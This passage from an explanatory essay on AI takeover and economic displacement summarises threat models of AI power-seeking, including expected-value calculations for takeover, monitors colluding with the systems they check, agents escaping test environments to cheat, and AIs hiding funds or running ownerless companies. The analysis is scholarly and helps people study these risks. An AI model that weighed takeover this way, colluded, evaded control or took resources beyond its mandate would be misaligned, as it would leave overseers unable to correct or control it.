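| Case | Chance of success | Value of cooperating | Expected value of an attempt | Better choice |
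|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 95% | 60 | 83 | Takeover |
| Success is unlikely | 20% | 60 | −22 | Cooperation |
| Aversion to lying and hacking rises from 10 to 40 | 95% | 60 | 54.5 | Cooperation |
| Developers offer more computing power | 95% | 85 | 83 | Cooperation |
| Modest goal: power is worth only 61, with no aversion | 95% | 60 | 55.5 | Cooperation |
| The same modest goal, with certain success | 100% | 60 | 61 | Takeover |

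The last two rows resemble the case of the 32 paperclips. An AI that would gain almost nothing from ruling the world has a reason to take over only if trying carries almost no risk. In this example, its chance of success would have to be above 99%.

The number of routes to power also matters. A strong aversion to lying may deter an AI that could gain power only by lying. But an AI with thousands of routes may find one that the aversion does not cover, such as misleading people with statements that are each true. Carlsmith thinks this problem might be manageable if developers had good control over an AI's aversions, because they could then add aversions to manipulation, hacking and anything else they would not approve of.

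This explains why so much of the older literature could treat takeover as the obvious choice. It assumed a superintelligence with something like a decisive strategic advantage, which could take over easily and in many different ways. Failure would then be too unlikely to matter, and the AI could choose a method that avoided anything it disliked doing. Even a slight preference for having the power would be enough reason to take over. For a weaker AI, the choice depends on the details of its goals and options.

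### Power that depends on AI not taking it

Carlsmith does not think the first superintelligence would necessarily have such an advantage, though he finds it disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very fast. Many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist. Some would have spent months improving computer security and would be monitoring the new system, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own.

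But people would then be relying on those other systems. Carlsmith defines a "global vulnerability condition" as a situation in which humanity keeps its power only because people succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, because AI systems with a real chance of seizing power choose not to, or both. For example, a company might know that its AI could get past every security measure and rely on it not wanting to. The vulnerability would be local if the AI could at worst tamper with its own training, and global if the AI could escape and had a significant chance of taking over the world.

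Several AI systems could create this vulnerability even if none of them could take over alone. They might coordinate, with a monitoring system colluding with the system it was supposed to check and approving actions it recognised as dangerous. They might also fail without coordinating. For example, one company's AI might go rogue, and a second company's AI might also stop taking instructions when people asked it to help stop the first.

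A takeover by several systems needs more to go wrong than a takeover by one. Many systems would have to be misaligned, and in the coordinated case they would also have to be able to strike a deal with each other and prefer it to a deal that left people a share of power. These failures might not be independent, because copies of a model share its flaws and companies that train their models in similar ways may produce similar flaws. Carlsmith suggests that people could rely less on such systems by using narrower tools for some of the monitoring, since checking code for backdoors does not require a system with long-term goals. Still, he thinks that the default path to superintelligent agents leads to global vulnerability of some kind. Even then, the systems might never attempt a takeover, and if they did, people's restrictions on them might stop it.

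### Is power worth its cost?

Grace points out that she wants a good romance but spends no time trying to take over the universe to find one. Taking over might help if it took no effort or money, but it is so difficult and expensive that the idea is absurd. Someone who cared only about winning a timed game of chess would likewise not leave the board to earn money for better coaching. AI systems might find a takeover far easier than she would, but someone would have to show that it is easy enough to be worthwhile.

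She also questions the assumption that useful AI will pursue a goal by every available means. A system could try to make a supermarket chain profitable as a good employee would, by planning ahead and watching competitors, without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains. Customers may prefer such systems, since employers often choose people who follow the rules over people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But customers also pay for agents that can cope with situations nobody foresaw, which favours systems that search more widely for solutions. Grace accepts that economic pressure pushes towards more goal-directed AI but doubts that it pushes all the way to the dangerous kind.

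Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence conflates claims of very different strength. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals, and the second is that the agent will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

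Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner's theorem. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there, so designers could prevent power-seeking by offering it. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, then the number of states is a poor guide to how agents will behave. Thorstad adds that the number of crimes he could commit against an old lady crossing the street does not make him more likely to commit one. Training does not assign values at random, so the share of possible values that favour power is not the probability that an AI will have such values.

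In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines what an AI would choose if its desires were random. He finds that rational choice would favour options that leave less to chance or that preserve the AI's present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people could close options off by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

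Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth. He thinks the claim may be of little use for prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the illustrative numbers, where even the AI with the modest goal chose takeover once success was certain. The objections are therefore strongest against the claim that ordinary AI systems will seek to rule the world, and weaker when people have already let an AI reach a position from which it could easily do so.

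### Intelligence supplied as services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) denies that advanced AI has to work the way the first premise describes. He proposes that people could have superintelligent abilities in the form of many services, each with a limited task. A translation system could use detailed knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives to improve its translations and still do nothing but translate. AI research could be divided up in the same way. Some systems would propose designs, others would train and test them, and AI would improve rapidly without any system rewriting itself.

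Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a goal that has strict limits on time and resources, and an AI with such a goal would have little use for power. He also thinks that collusion among AI systems would be easy to disrupt. People could have several different systems propose answers, have others look for faults in them, and give none of the systems any memory of earlier problems. A deceptive proposer would then have to rely on critics to stay silent, even though it had never dealt with them and they had been trained to expose it.

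He does not claim that this would make AI safe. Services could help people build addictive products, commit crimes or develop the dangerous agents that the model is meant to avoid. The system as a whole might also drift towards acquiring resources through a kind of natural selection, even if no component had that goal.

The model has done less well as a forecast than as a design. Language models turned out to be general systems that can easily act as agents, and by 2023 he thought developers would probably build general agents even though there was an alternative. Agents save customers from having to decide each step, and a customer who wants more money may prefer one agent that looks for any way to earn it. But much of the work companies give agents today still consists of separate tasks with a clear end, so his model describes part of the present market.

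Limiting AI to services without long-term goals would do little to prevent displacement. A government could use such services for all its planning, policing and accounting, and it would then need its citizens no more than if it used agents with long-term goals.

### The comparison with corporations

Defenders of the fourth premise often point out that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace thinks this gives individual intelligence too much credit. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can buy drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and cooperation built up over many generations. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat more intelligent than any human might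 likewise gain little power, especially if nobody trusted it, paid it or gave it legal rights.

AI systems could overcome part of this disadvantage because they can be copied, and copies of one model can share what they learn far faster than people can. A large enough group of them could have some of the advantages of a society. Grace accepts that AI may cooperate better than people, and her argument is mainly a reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could win quickly.

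She also tests the whole argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual could, and seek money and influence. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from humans long ago. They cause serious harm, but few people expect them to destroy humanity, so the argument must be missing something.

One reply is that corporations are made of people. Employees have conflicting interests and can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist, which makes a large conspiracy hard to keep secret. A corporation also makes decisions at human speed and cannot copy its best engineer. Grace anticipates such replies and answers that the argument then needs to include these differences. That is a reasonable demand, and Carlsmith's framework partly meets it because it covers what an AI could do, what would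 stop it and how likely it would be to succeed. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could be confident that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

The comparison is also less reassuring once AI has begun displacing people. Most of a corporation's internal restraints depend on its having employees, and by the end of version A the freight company had hardly any left.

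## What would make an AI an independent economic actor

A freight company that has replaced nearly all its employees with software still belongs to its shareholders, however good the software is. An AI becomes an independent economic actor only if it controls money or property instead of the shareholders, whether in fact, in law or both.

### Working, trading, holding and owning

The freight software plans routes, and the company keeps the money it used to pay planners. The software has no more claim to that money than the trucks do, and it would have none even if it did every job in the company.

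Suppose the company then lets the software buy diesel, rent warehouse space and accept orders. The software now makes hundreds of transactions a day, and each one binds the company, which owns the diesel and must pay for it even if the software orders too much. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as the current legal approach to AI in general. A legal person is anyone or anything, including a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. No AI has that status, so the law attributes an AI's actions to a legal person and, at least in principle, to the people behind it.

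The software holds resources in practice if it moves some of the company's revenue into an account and is the only one with the password. The company still legally owns the money, but nobody there can spend it. A judge can order a bank to return the money, but cryptocurrency can be spent by whoever has the key, so a judge would have to find a way to get the key from the software or from the people who run its servers.

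To legally hold resources for its own ends, the software needs more than the password to an account. Suppose the account belongs to a separate company that no person owns, and whose rules require it to do whatever the software decides. The separate company earned its money by selling route planning to the freight company at an ordinary price. If the freight company's shareholders sued to get the money back, they could lose, and the courts would then be protecting the funds from the software's former owners.

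Being independent in law and acting for its own ends are separate conditions. A company without owners could still follow its founder's rules, much as a charitable foundation whose founder has died has no owner but still pursues the goals a person chose for it. An AI with its own goals could be an independent actor even if its only access to resources was a stolen password, as long as no owner could overrule it. Legal ownership mainly adds security. An owner can borrow against the money and call the police if someone takes it, while an embezzler has to hide it.

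### Machines as entities that absorb resources

These distinctions leave open what would happen to everyone else if machines came to command a large share of resources. Korinek (2018) models this in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. He imagines an observer from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking little black boxes and cannot tell which is in control. Economists normally treat people as agents and machines as objects, so a person's food counts as consumption and a new machine counts as investment. Korinek instead models both as entities that absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves, supply services such as labour, and multiply or die out depending on how much they absorb.

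The core of the model is two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A*ʰ*L*ʰ, *A*ᵐ*L*ᵐ, *T*)

*X*ʰ + *X*ᵐ = *Y*

The superscripts h and m stand for humans and machines. *Y* is everything the economy produces in one period. *L*ʰ and *L*ᵐ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *A*ʰ and *A*ᵐ measure how productive each unit of that labour is. *T* is an input that nobody can make more of, such as land. *F* is the production function, which gives the output from any combination of these inputs. *X*ʰ and *X*ᵐ are the amounts of output that humans and machines use, so the second equation means that together they use everything produced.

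Each population, human or machine, grows if its members absorb more resources than they need to maintain their numbers and shrinks if they absorb less. The absorption frontier is the set of combinations of human and machine numbers that the economy can sustain indefinitely. A point on the frontier shows how the two groups divide the resources.

The scarce input *T* matters more as machines improve. *The Economics of Transformative AI* notes that since the Industrial Revolution people have been able to build more machines and factories but not to multiply workers in the same way. Labour became the bottleneck, and its scarcity raised wages and led to a twentyfold rise in living standards in advanced economies. If AI makes human-level intelligence reproducible too, the bottleneck could move to inputs such as land and energy, and the income would go to whoever held them.

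### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are not Korinek's, but the set-up follows a special case in Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), where machines can directly replace human workers. Let output be

*Y* = √((*N*ₕ + *A* × *N*ₘ) × 100)

where *N*ₕ is the number of humans, *N*ₘ is the number of machines, *A* is how much work a machine does compared with a human, and 100 is the amount of land. Each human and each machine needs 1 unit of output per period. Because of the square root, doubling the workers on the same land raises output by only about 41%.

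Without machines, 100 humans produce √(100 × 100) = 100 units, which is exactly what they need.

If we now add ten machines that each do a quarter of a human's work, *A* is 0.25 and the number of humans must satisfy *N*ₕ + 10 = √((*N*ₕ + 2.5) × 100), which gives about 82. The ten machines take the places of about 18 humans, because each machine uses a full unit and adds less than a sixth of one.

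If *A* is 4, the first machine adds about 2 units and uses only 1, so the surplus can support more people. The number of humans rises to a peak of about 133, with 67 machines. By then the land is so crowded with workers that another machine would add only the 1 unit it needs. Each machine beyond that reduces the number of humans the land can support. With 200 machines there are 100 humans, as many as with no machines, and with 400 there are none.

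| Machines (*A* = 4) | Humans | Total output | Earnings of each machine | Machines' share of income from land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – | 0% |
| 67 | 133 | 200 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 0.50 | 100% |

The last two columns assume a competitive market, in which a worker earns what one more worker of the same kind would add. In this example, landowners then receive half of all output. With 67 machines, each machine earns exactly its upkeep and people receive all the income from land. Korinek points out that this can be described either as people owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke". With 200 machines, each one earns a third less than its upkeep, so the machines can survive only if they also receive 44% of the income from land.

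In this example, machines with productivity *A* below 2 could never increase the number of humans. Above that level, the same machines can either help people or compete with them, depending on who controls the land.

An economy with 400 machines and no people still works, because the machines use all 400 units they produce. Korinek uses this kind of case to reject the idea that an economy needs humans to buy its products. Critch and Krueger reached the same conclusion by a different argument in ARCHES.

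### How far the model can be trusted

Korinek also derives that, in the long run, if machines keep becoming more productive, human labour loses its value and the human population falls towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep. The second is that machines have no use for the scarce resources people need, such as farmland. The third is that machines need something only human labour can produce.

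The first condition looks stricter than necessary, at least in the simple example above. If people permanently kept half of the income from land and machines received the other half, the economy would support about 93 humans with *A* at 4. With *A* at 100, it would support about 1,900, even though wages would cover less than 1% of each person's needs. In this example, people disappear only if they keep losing land. Davidson and Millidge disagree about whether existing owners would keep losing their share in this way.

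*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) gives horses as a historical example. For centuries horses consumed hay, supplied work and lived in symbiosis with people, until tractors made them useless on farms. The comparison is alarming if people have only their labour to offer, but people, unlike horses, can also own land and vote to tax the machines that replace them.

The model also assumes, as Thomas Malthus did in 1798, that populations grow whenever they have resources to spare. Korinek considers that view relevant mainly to poorer countries today. In rich countries, families have become smaller as incomes have risen. The number of humans in the example is therefore better read as a measure of the resources people command than as a population forecast.

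A more serious difficulty for judging independence is that machines can absorb resources without controlling how they are spent. When a company builds a data centre, the machines use electricity because shareholders expect a profit. Korinek estimates from the US national accounts for 2018 that people absorbed 68% of domestic spending through consumption and machines absorbed 18% through investment, with government spending shared between them. He thinks the machine figure is much too low, because companies record most spending on their software and systems as ordinary costs, but it also counts new houses as spending on machines. A rise in the machine share would be equally consistent with displacement, in which owners choose to spend more on machines, and with machines spending on themselves.

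### Two routes to commanding resources

According to Korinek, machines could gain control of resources either within the system of property rights or outside it. Within it, a machine would start with some wealth and add to it by being more productive or more patient than people. Patience matters because an investor who reinvests nearly all of each year's income will eventually be richer than one who spends half of it, even if both start with the same amount and earn the same return.

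If property rights did not constrain it, a machine could use superior intelligence to take more than a market would pay it, or it could use force. Korinek mentions computer viruses as an example. A virus that mines cryptocurrency uses the processor and electricity of someone else's computer.

An AI could extract resources without breaking into anything. Economists use the term "agency rent" for what managers can keep for themselves because owners cannot check what they do. A chief executive who flies by private jet at the company's expense is collecting an agency rent. The freight system in version B does the same when it buys far more computing capacity than freight requires. If it recorded the purchase as a normal business cost, the shareholders might approve it every year. They would own the servers but be paying for capacity that none of them wanted. An AI could gain its first resources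 this way while it was still legally a tool.

Korinek sees high-tech corporations as an early form of such entities, because they use huge resources to improve themselves and build up wealth while their shareholders have little control. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where he taught, describes two possible futures from his later work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. In one, the richest people use technology to give themselves superhuman intelligence. In the other, autonomous machines separate from humanity. Ordinary people lose out in both futures, but they lose out to machines only in the second.

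### Agents that trade for their owners

An economy can change a lot before any AI acts for itself. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey what might happen when AI agents buy, sell and manage on people's behalf. Their chapter mostly lists open questions for economists, and the evidence is better for some parts than others.

The evidence is strongest for prices. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments and a study of German petrol stations in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to find that a lower price would be more profitable. The extra profit from the higher prices goes to the human owners.

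Agents that shop for people will sometimes misjudge what their users want. In a large market these mistakes cancel out if they are independent and not biased in any direction. But if millions of people use copies of the same agent, and it slightly favours one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. Copied agents can also fail at the same time. Hadfield and Koh point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

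Bargaining could also suffer if owners make their AI agents too stubborn. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are can often help you. Human negotiators have their own temperaments, but an owner could in theory give an AI agent any temperament. If a freight company and its customer each chose an agent that refused to make even small concessions, a truck might leave empty although both sides would have gained from filling it. But AI agents may be able to make commitments that people cannot. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Two programs that can read each other's code could still cooperate, for instance if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

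AI could also change who owns the economy by removing limits on the size of companies. Large firms become less efficient because people communicate slowly and some avoid work, and AI agents might do neither. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large firms that operate across many industries. People would still own these firms, though perhaps only a small number of people would.

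The same survey helps explain how the managers in version A lost the final say. It describes a model by Zhong in which decisions pass along a chain and each member may correct an error or introduce a new one. Under certain conditions, the member with the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing one should decide last. Suppose a freight manager corrects 60% of bad decisions and spoils 10% of good ones, a ratio of 6, while the software corrects only 50% but spoils 5%, a ratio of 10. The software should decide last, even though the manager corrects more errors. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-makers today are likely to be human, but they don't think this is inevitable.

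In all these cases the agents work for someone else, but that claim becomes harder to maintain when an agent causes damage. A government could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and owners will find it hard to foresee much of what an agent does if they only tell it to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

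As an alternative, Hadfield and Koh consider treating AI agents like corporations, as legal persons that others can sue. Holding the agents to account this way would mean giving them assets in their own names that a court could seize, since winning a lawsuit against an AI with no money would be pointless. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues against this kind of personhood, partly because AI can take part in commerce without it. Personhood could also protect people who ought to pay. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should compensate the people it injured.

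### A company with no owners

An AI might not need legal rights of its own to hold property, though other writers propose granting them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software can already get most of what it needs from the American limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. They run it under a private contract called an operating agreement, which can include almost any terms.

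*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a founder could put software in control of an LLC. The founder creates the LLC, becomes its only member, and adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever the software decides. The founder then transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC and leaves. The LLC can still own trucks, sign contracts and sue, but no person inside it can overrule the software.

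A simple, unintelligent program could run such a company by reselling computing time, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit can lose by default. Software could therefore become economically independent in law with capabilities far below superintelligence.

The last step, leaving the LLC without members, is the most controversial. Under a model law on which more than twenty states have based their own, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that this rule is only a default, which an operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

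Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replies that courts would not accept this. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition does not override the part of the same statute that expressly allows an LLC to continue for a time without members. His answer is convincing for a temporary gap, such as one after a sole owner dies. But a legislature that allowed such a gap may not have meant to allow a company that never has an owner again, and a judge could reasonably treat the two cases differently.

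Bayern also describes two ways around the problem. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would still have a member, but neither would have a human member. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no. At most 980 members could then vote for a change, so the members could never overrule the software. Once one state accepts either arrangement, other states would normally recognise the company, because the law of its home state governs its internal affairs.

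Outsiders might never learn that software runs a company. An LLC does not usually have to publish its operating agreement, and *How to Count AIs* points out that many states do not require it to disclose its owners either. Someone who sold a house to such a company would have no reason to ask who was behind it. Despite any secrecy or clever drafting, the state can still regulate the company and may be able to seek its dissolution. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki found the prospect of such companies so dangerous that he wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument.

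An AI could also end up without an owner by accident. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If the record of who owned it were lost, it could carry on as before. It might do better than its competitors because it would be hard to tax. Some owners might therefore give up ownership deliberately and keep using the service.

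He proposes giving such systems new owners. If nobody can trace the owner of a program running on a large cloud provider's servers, the law could award it to the first party to take control of it. If taking control would cost more than the program is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. This might work well for a newsletter, but less well for an AI that could change its passwords and move to another server whenever someone came close, because the bounty hunter would need to be better at computer security than the AI.

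### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may pass the first American statute that names AI agents as company managers. A draft bill in the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). At the agent's direction, the AIC could own and sell property, take on obligations, and sue in its own name.

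An AIC would not be an independent actor under the definition used here, because it would need one member, a person or an ordinary Delaware company, who would receive its profits. The member would have to provide enough capital but would not owe the AIC's debts beyond that, except in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The member would also have to swear that they had the technical means to terminate the agent. State officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and the trial would end after 30 months. The bill also defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals".

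The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which would block the simplest use of Bayern's two-company method. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC. Whether a person must always be at the end of the chain therefore depends partly on general LLC law, on which Bayern and Scherer disagree, and partly on how carefully the committee that admits companies to the trial checks who is behind them.

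Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and would drive AI-run businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A registered company with capital at least gives injured people someone to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would run the trial, and Nay heads the company leading its development, according to Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026). Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that the bill would exempt many of the trial's records from the state's freedom of information law, so the public might learn little about how the agents behaved. In October the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By mid-November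 no legislator had introduced the bill.

Bayern accepts that legislatures could also repeal the statutes his method relies on. An AI that held property through an LLC without members could lose it after a single vote in a state legislature, so it would have a reason to try to influence that vote.

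## What political power an AI would need to run things

Courts and the police, as well as legislatures, could take an AI's property away. A court can freeze its accounts, and the police can disconnect its servers. To keep its property when people want it back, the AI would need power over these institutions, or enough power of other kinds to ignore them.

Most arguments about takeover are meant to show that AI systems could gain a great deal of power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes that they will and asks whether people would then lose their own power.

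### Power over people and power to do things

Power-over is the ability to get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't do, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains the power to do something new. The coach does not disempower the players, because they agree to the coach's decisions and benefit from them. Bales reserves "domination" for power over people that is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can ignore their interests.

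When one party dominates another, the dominated party loses power. Power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals, is different because several parties can gain it at once. A researcher who finds a cure, for example, can become rich while patients gain years of healthy life. The thesis that almost any goal favours seeking power is about power-to, so it does not imply that people would end up with less power.

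Besides domination, Bales describes two other ways people could lose power. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator might leave nearly everyone without a say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

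### How AI power could cost people theirs

An AI could want power over people in order to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But a weak AI could not control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that it has to exist, since any AI strong enough to control people might also be strong enough to do without them. If AI improves gradually and passes through this zone, it might dominate people only temporarily.

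Even in that zone, force would have to work better for the AI than trade. A country that wants another country's goods can buy them or invade, and war is often expensive even for the winner. An AI that used force would risk retaliation from people who had their own AI systems and might ally with its rivals, so it might do better to pay people. Trade can also give one side power over the other, as critics say of China's lending under its Belt and Road Initiative, but anyone making that argument about AI has to explain how ordinary business with it would become domination.

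An AI could incapacitate people by taking resources they need, without controlling them. Whether it would do so depends largely on the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system that has to give advice on one trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might never have enough. Such a system could take people's farmland even if they were useless to it and posed no threat. Many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect, though Bales does not examine this possibility in detail.

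Broad goals also matter for disenfranchisement, because an AI with a small task has little reason to direct all of civilisation unless doing so is very easy. Bales considers a case in which people keep the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because people have weapons that could survive an attack and strike back. People could govern themselves and live well, but they would have no influence over almost everything else. Bales leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment.

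The most radical outcomes therefore require AI that is far more capable than people, has very broad goals, and can take almost anything it wants. Bales considers the evidence for such AI speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Some premises look stronger than they did in 2024, especially the premises that AI will outperform people at relevant tasks and that people will voluntarily hand it power. The premise about broad goals has less support. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments did so to cheat on particular tasks, which is a narrow goal.

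All three losses could also occur through displacement, but in different ways:

| Loss | Through displacement | Through takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | People who control the AI gain unchecked power over everyone else | The AI controls people to use their labour or prevent resistance |
| Incapacitation | People lose their wages and nothing replaces the income | The AI takes land, energy or materials that people need |
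| Disenfranchisement | Even leaders only approve what AI systems have in effect decided | The AI directs civilisation towards its own goals |

In version A of the freight example, the drivers lose their wages and may be incapacitated if they have no other income. The shareholders are comfortable but have little say in how the company runs. In version B, the system can defy the shareholders and has influenced the law in its favour, but has no say over most of what happens in the country.

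### Comfortable people without a say

Imagine a country where AI does all the work and every citizen receives a generous income. Elections take place on schedule, and voters elect a party that promises to close an airport. The transport ministry's software then reports that closing it would leave hospitals short of medicine. No official knows enough to check the report or draw up another plan, so the airport stays open. The software has not disobeyed anyone, and its report may be correct.

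*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests judging whether these citizens still have influence by whether they can in practice shape the aims that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. If the new government could train its own engineers or pay for a second opinion from an independent system, the country would depend on AI, but its citizens would not be disenfranchised. If every such attempt failed for the same reason as the attempt to close the airport, the citizens would have lost their influence even though they kept their incomes and votes.

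Displacement alone could therefore disenfranchise a population even if its people live well. To disenfranchise all of humanity, it would also have to take influence away from presidents and company heads, which Davidson finds the hardest part of the gradual scenario to believe.

The citizens could lose control without the AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on. If the transport software broke down and nobody could repair it, both the voters and the software would have even less control over the airport. Control also depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. The citizens can still decide where to live and whom to marry, even though they cannot decide what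 happens to the airport.

### Whether the ability to interfere is enough

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even this outcome would be a disaster, because a pet with a kind owner is free only as long as the owner allows it.

The argument rests on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no control over it and the interfering party does not have to take account of their interests as they see them. A democratic government interferes in people's lives, but citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. According to Sparrow, people would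 have no such check on a friendly superintelligence, and only its own wishes would stop it from harming them. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, so a guarantee that its wishes would never change would not be enough.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. If it were, nobody who values freedom should want a perfectly good God to exist, since people could not overrule God either. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort, and argues that an AI able to stop it would be better than one that had to obey. Parents, too, have the power to interfere in their children's lives, and most people think they should have it. This comparison is limited, as Luck recognises, because adults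 have less need of a guardian and children eventually grow up. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to interfere for the right reasons, but is not confident that an AI would be the right one to have that power.

Sparrow and Luck disagree about the value of freedom, but both think an AI can dominate people merely by being able to interfere with them. Bales also thinks such domination would be likely if AI systems had enough power, and so focuses on whether they would use it. If they are right, people could be dominated under Carlsmith's "global vulnerability condition", in which AI systems could seize power but choose not to. This could happen without a takeover, for example if governments gradually gave AI systems control of their weapons and power grids.

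Pettit's later definition of domination, which Luck quotes, requires the ability to interfere intentionally, not just the ability to cause damage. A dam that could burst and flood a town does not dominate the town, though an engineer who could open its gates at will might. Software that only carries out instructions is more like the dam, and the power belongs to whoever gives the instructions. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten people's freedom from unaccountable power. On Pettit's definition, much of that power would belong to the companies that can change the algorithms.

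### AI as a fourth actor in society

Some writers think that AI can be a political actor even if it has no goals of its own. In *The Digital Gorilla*, named after the proverbial 800-pound gorilla that sits wherever it wants, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policymakers are wrong to treat all AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

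They call something an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. It does not have to be conscious or a legal person. They point out that businesses and officials negotiated with corporations and held them accountable before the law recognised corporations as persons. A market affects everyone's behaviour but is not an actor, because its prices result from many separate choices and nobody can attribute a particular decision to it. A fraud-detection system that freezes a bank account does make an identifiable decision.

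An actor can have economic power, power over what people accept as fact, power over how they interpret those facts, authority that others recognise as legitimate, and physical force. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, AI's power is most obvious in the two kinds that concern information. Its authority comes entirely from the people and institutions that rely on it. When school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic in 2020, the British government assigned grades with an algorithm that systematically marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. The algorithm could not explain a bad decision, apologise for it or promise to do better, as an official can.

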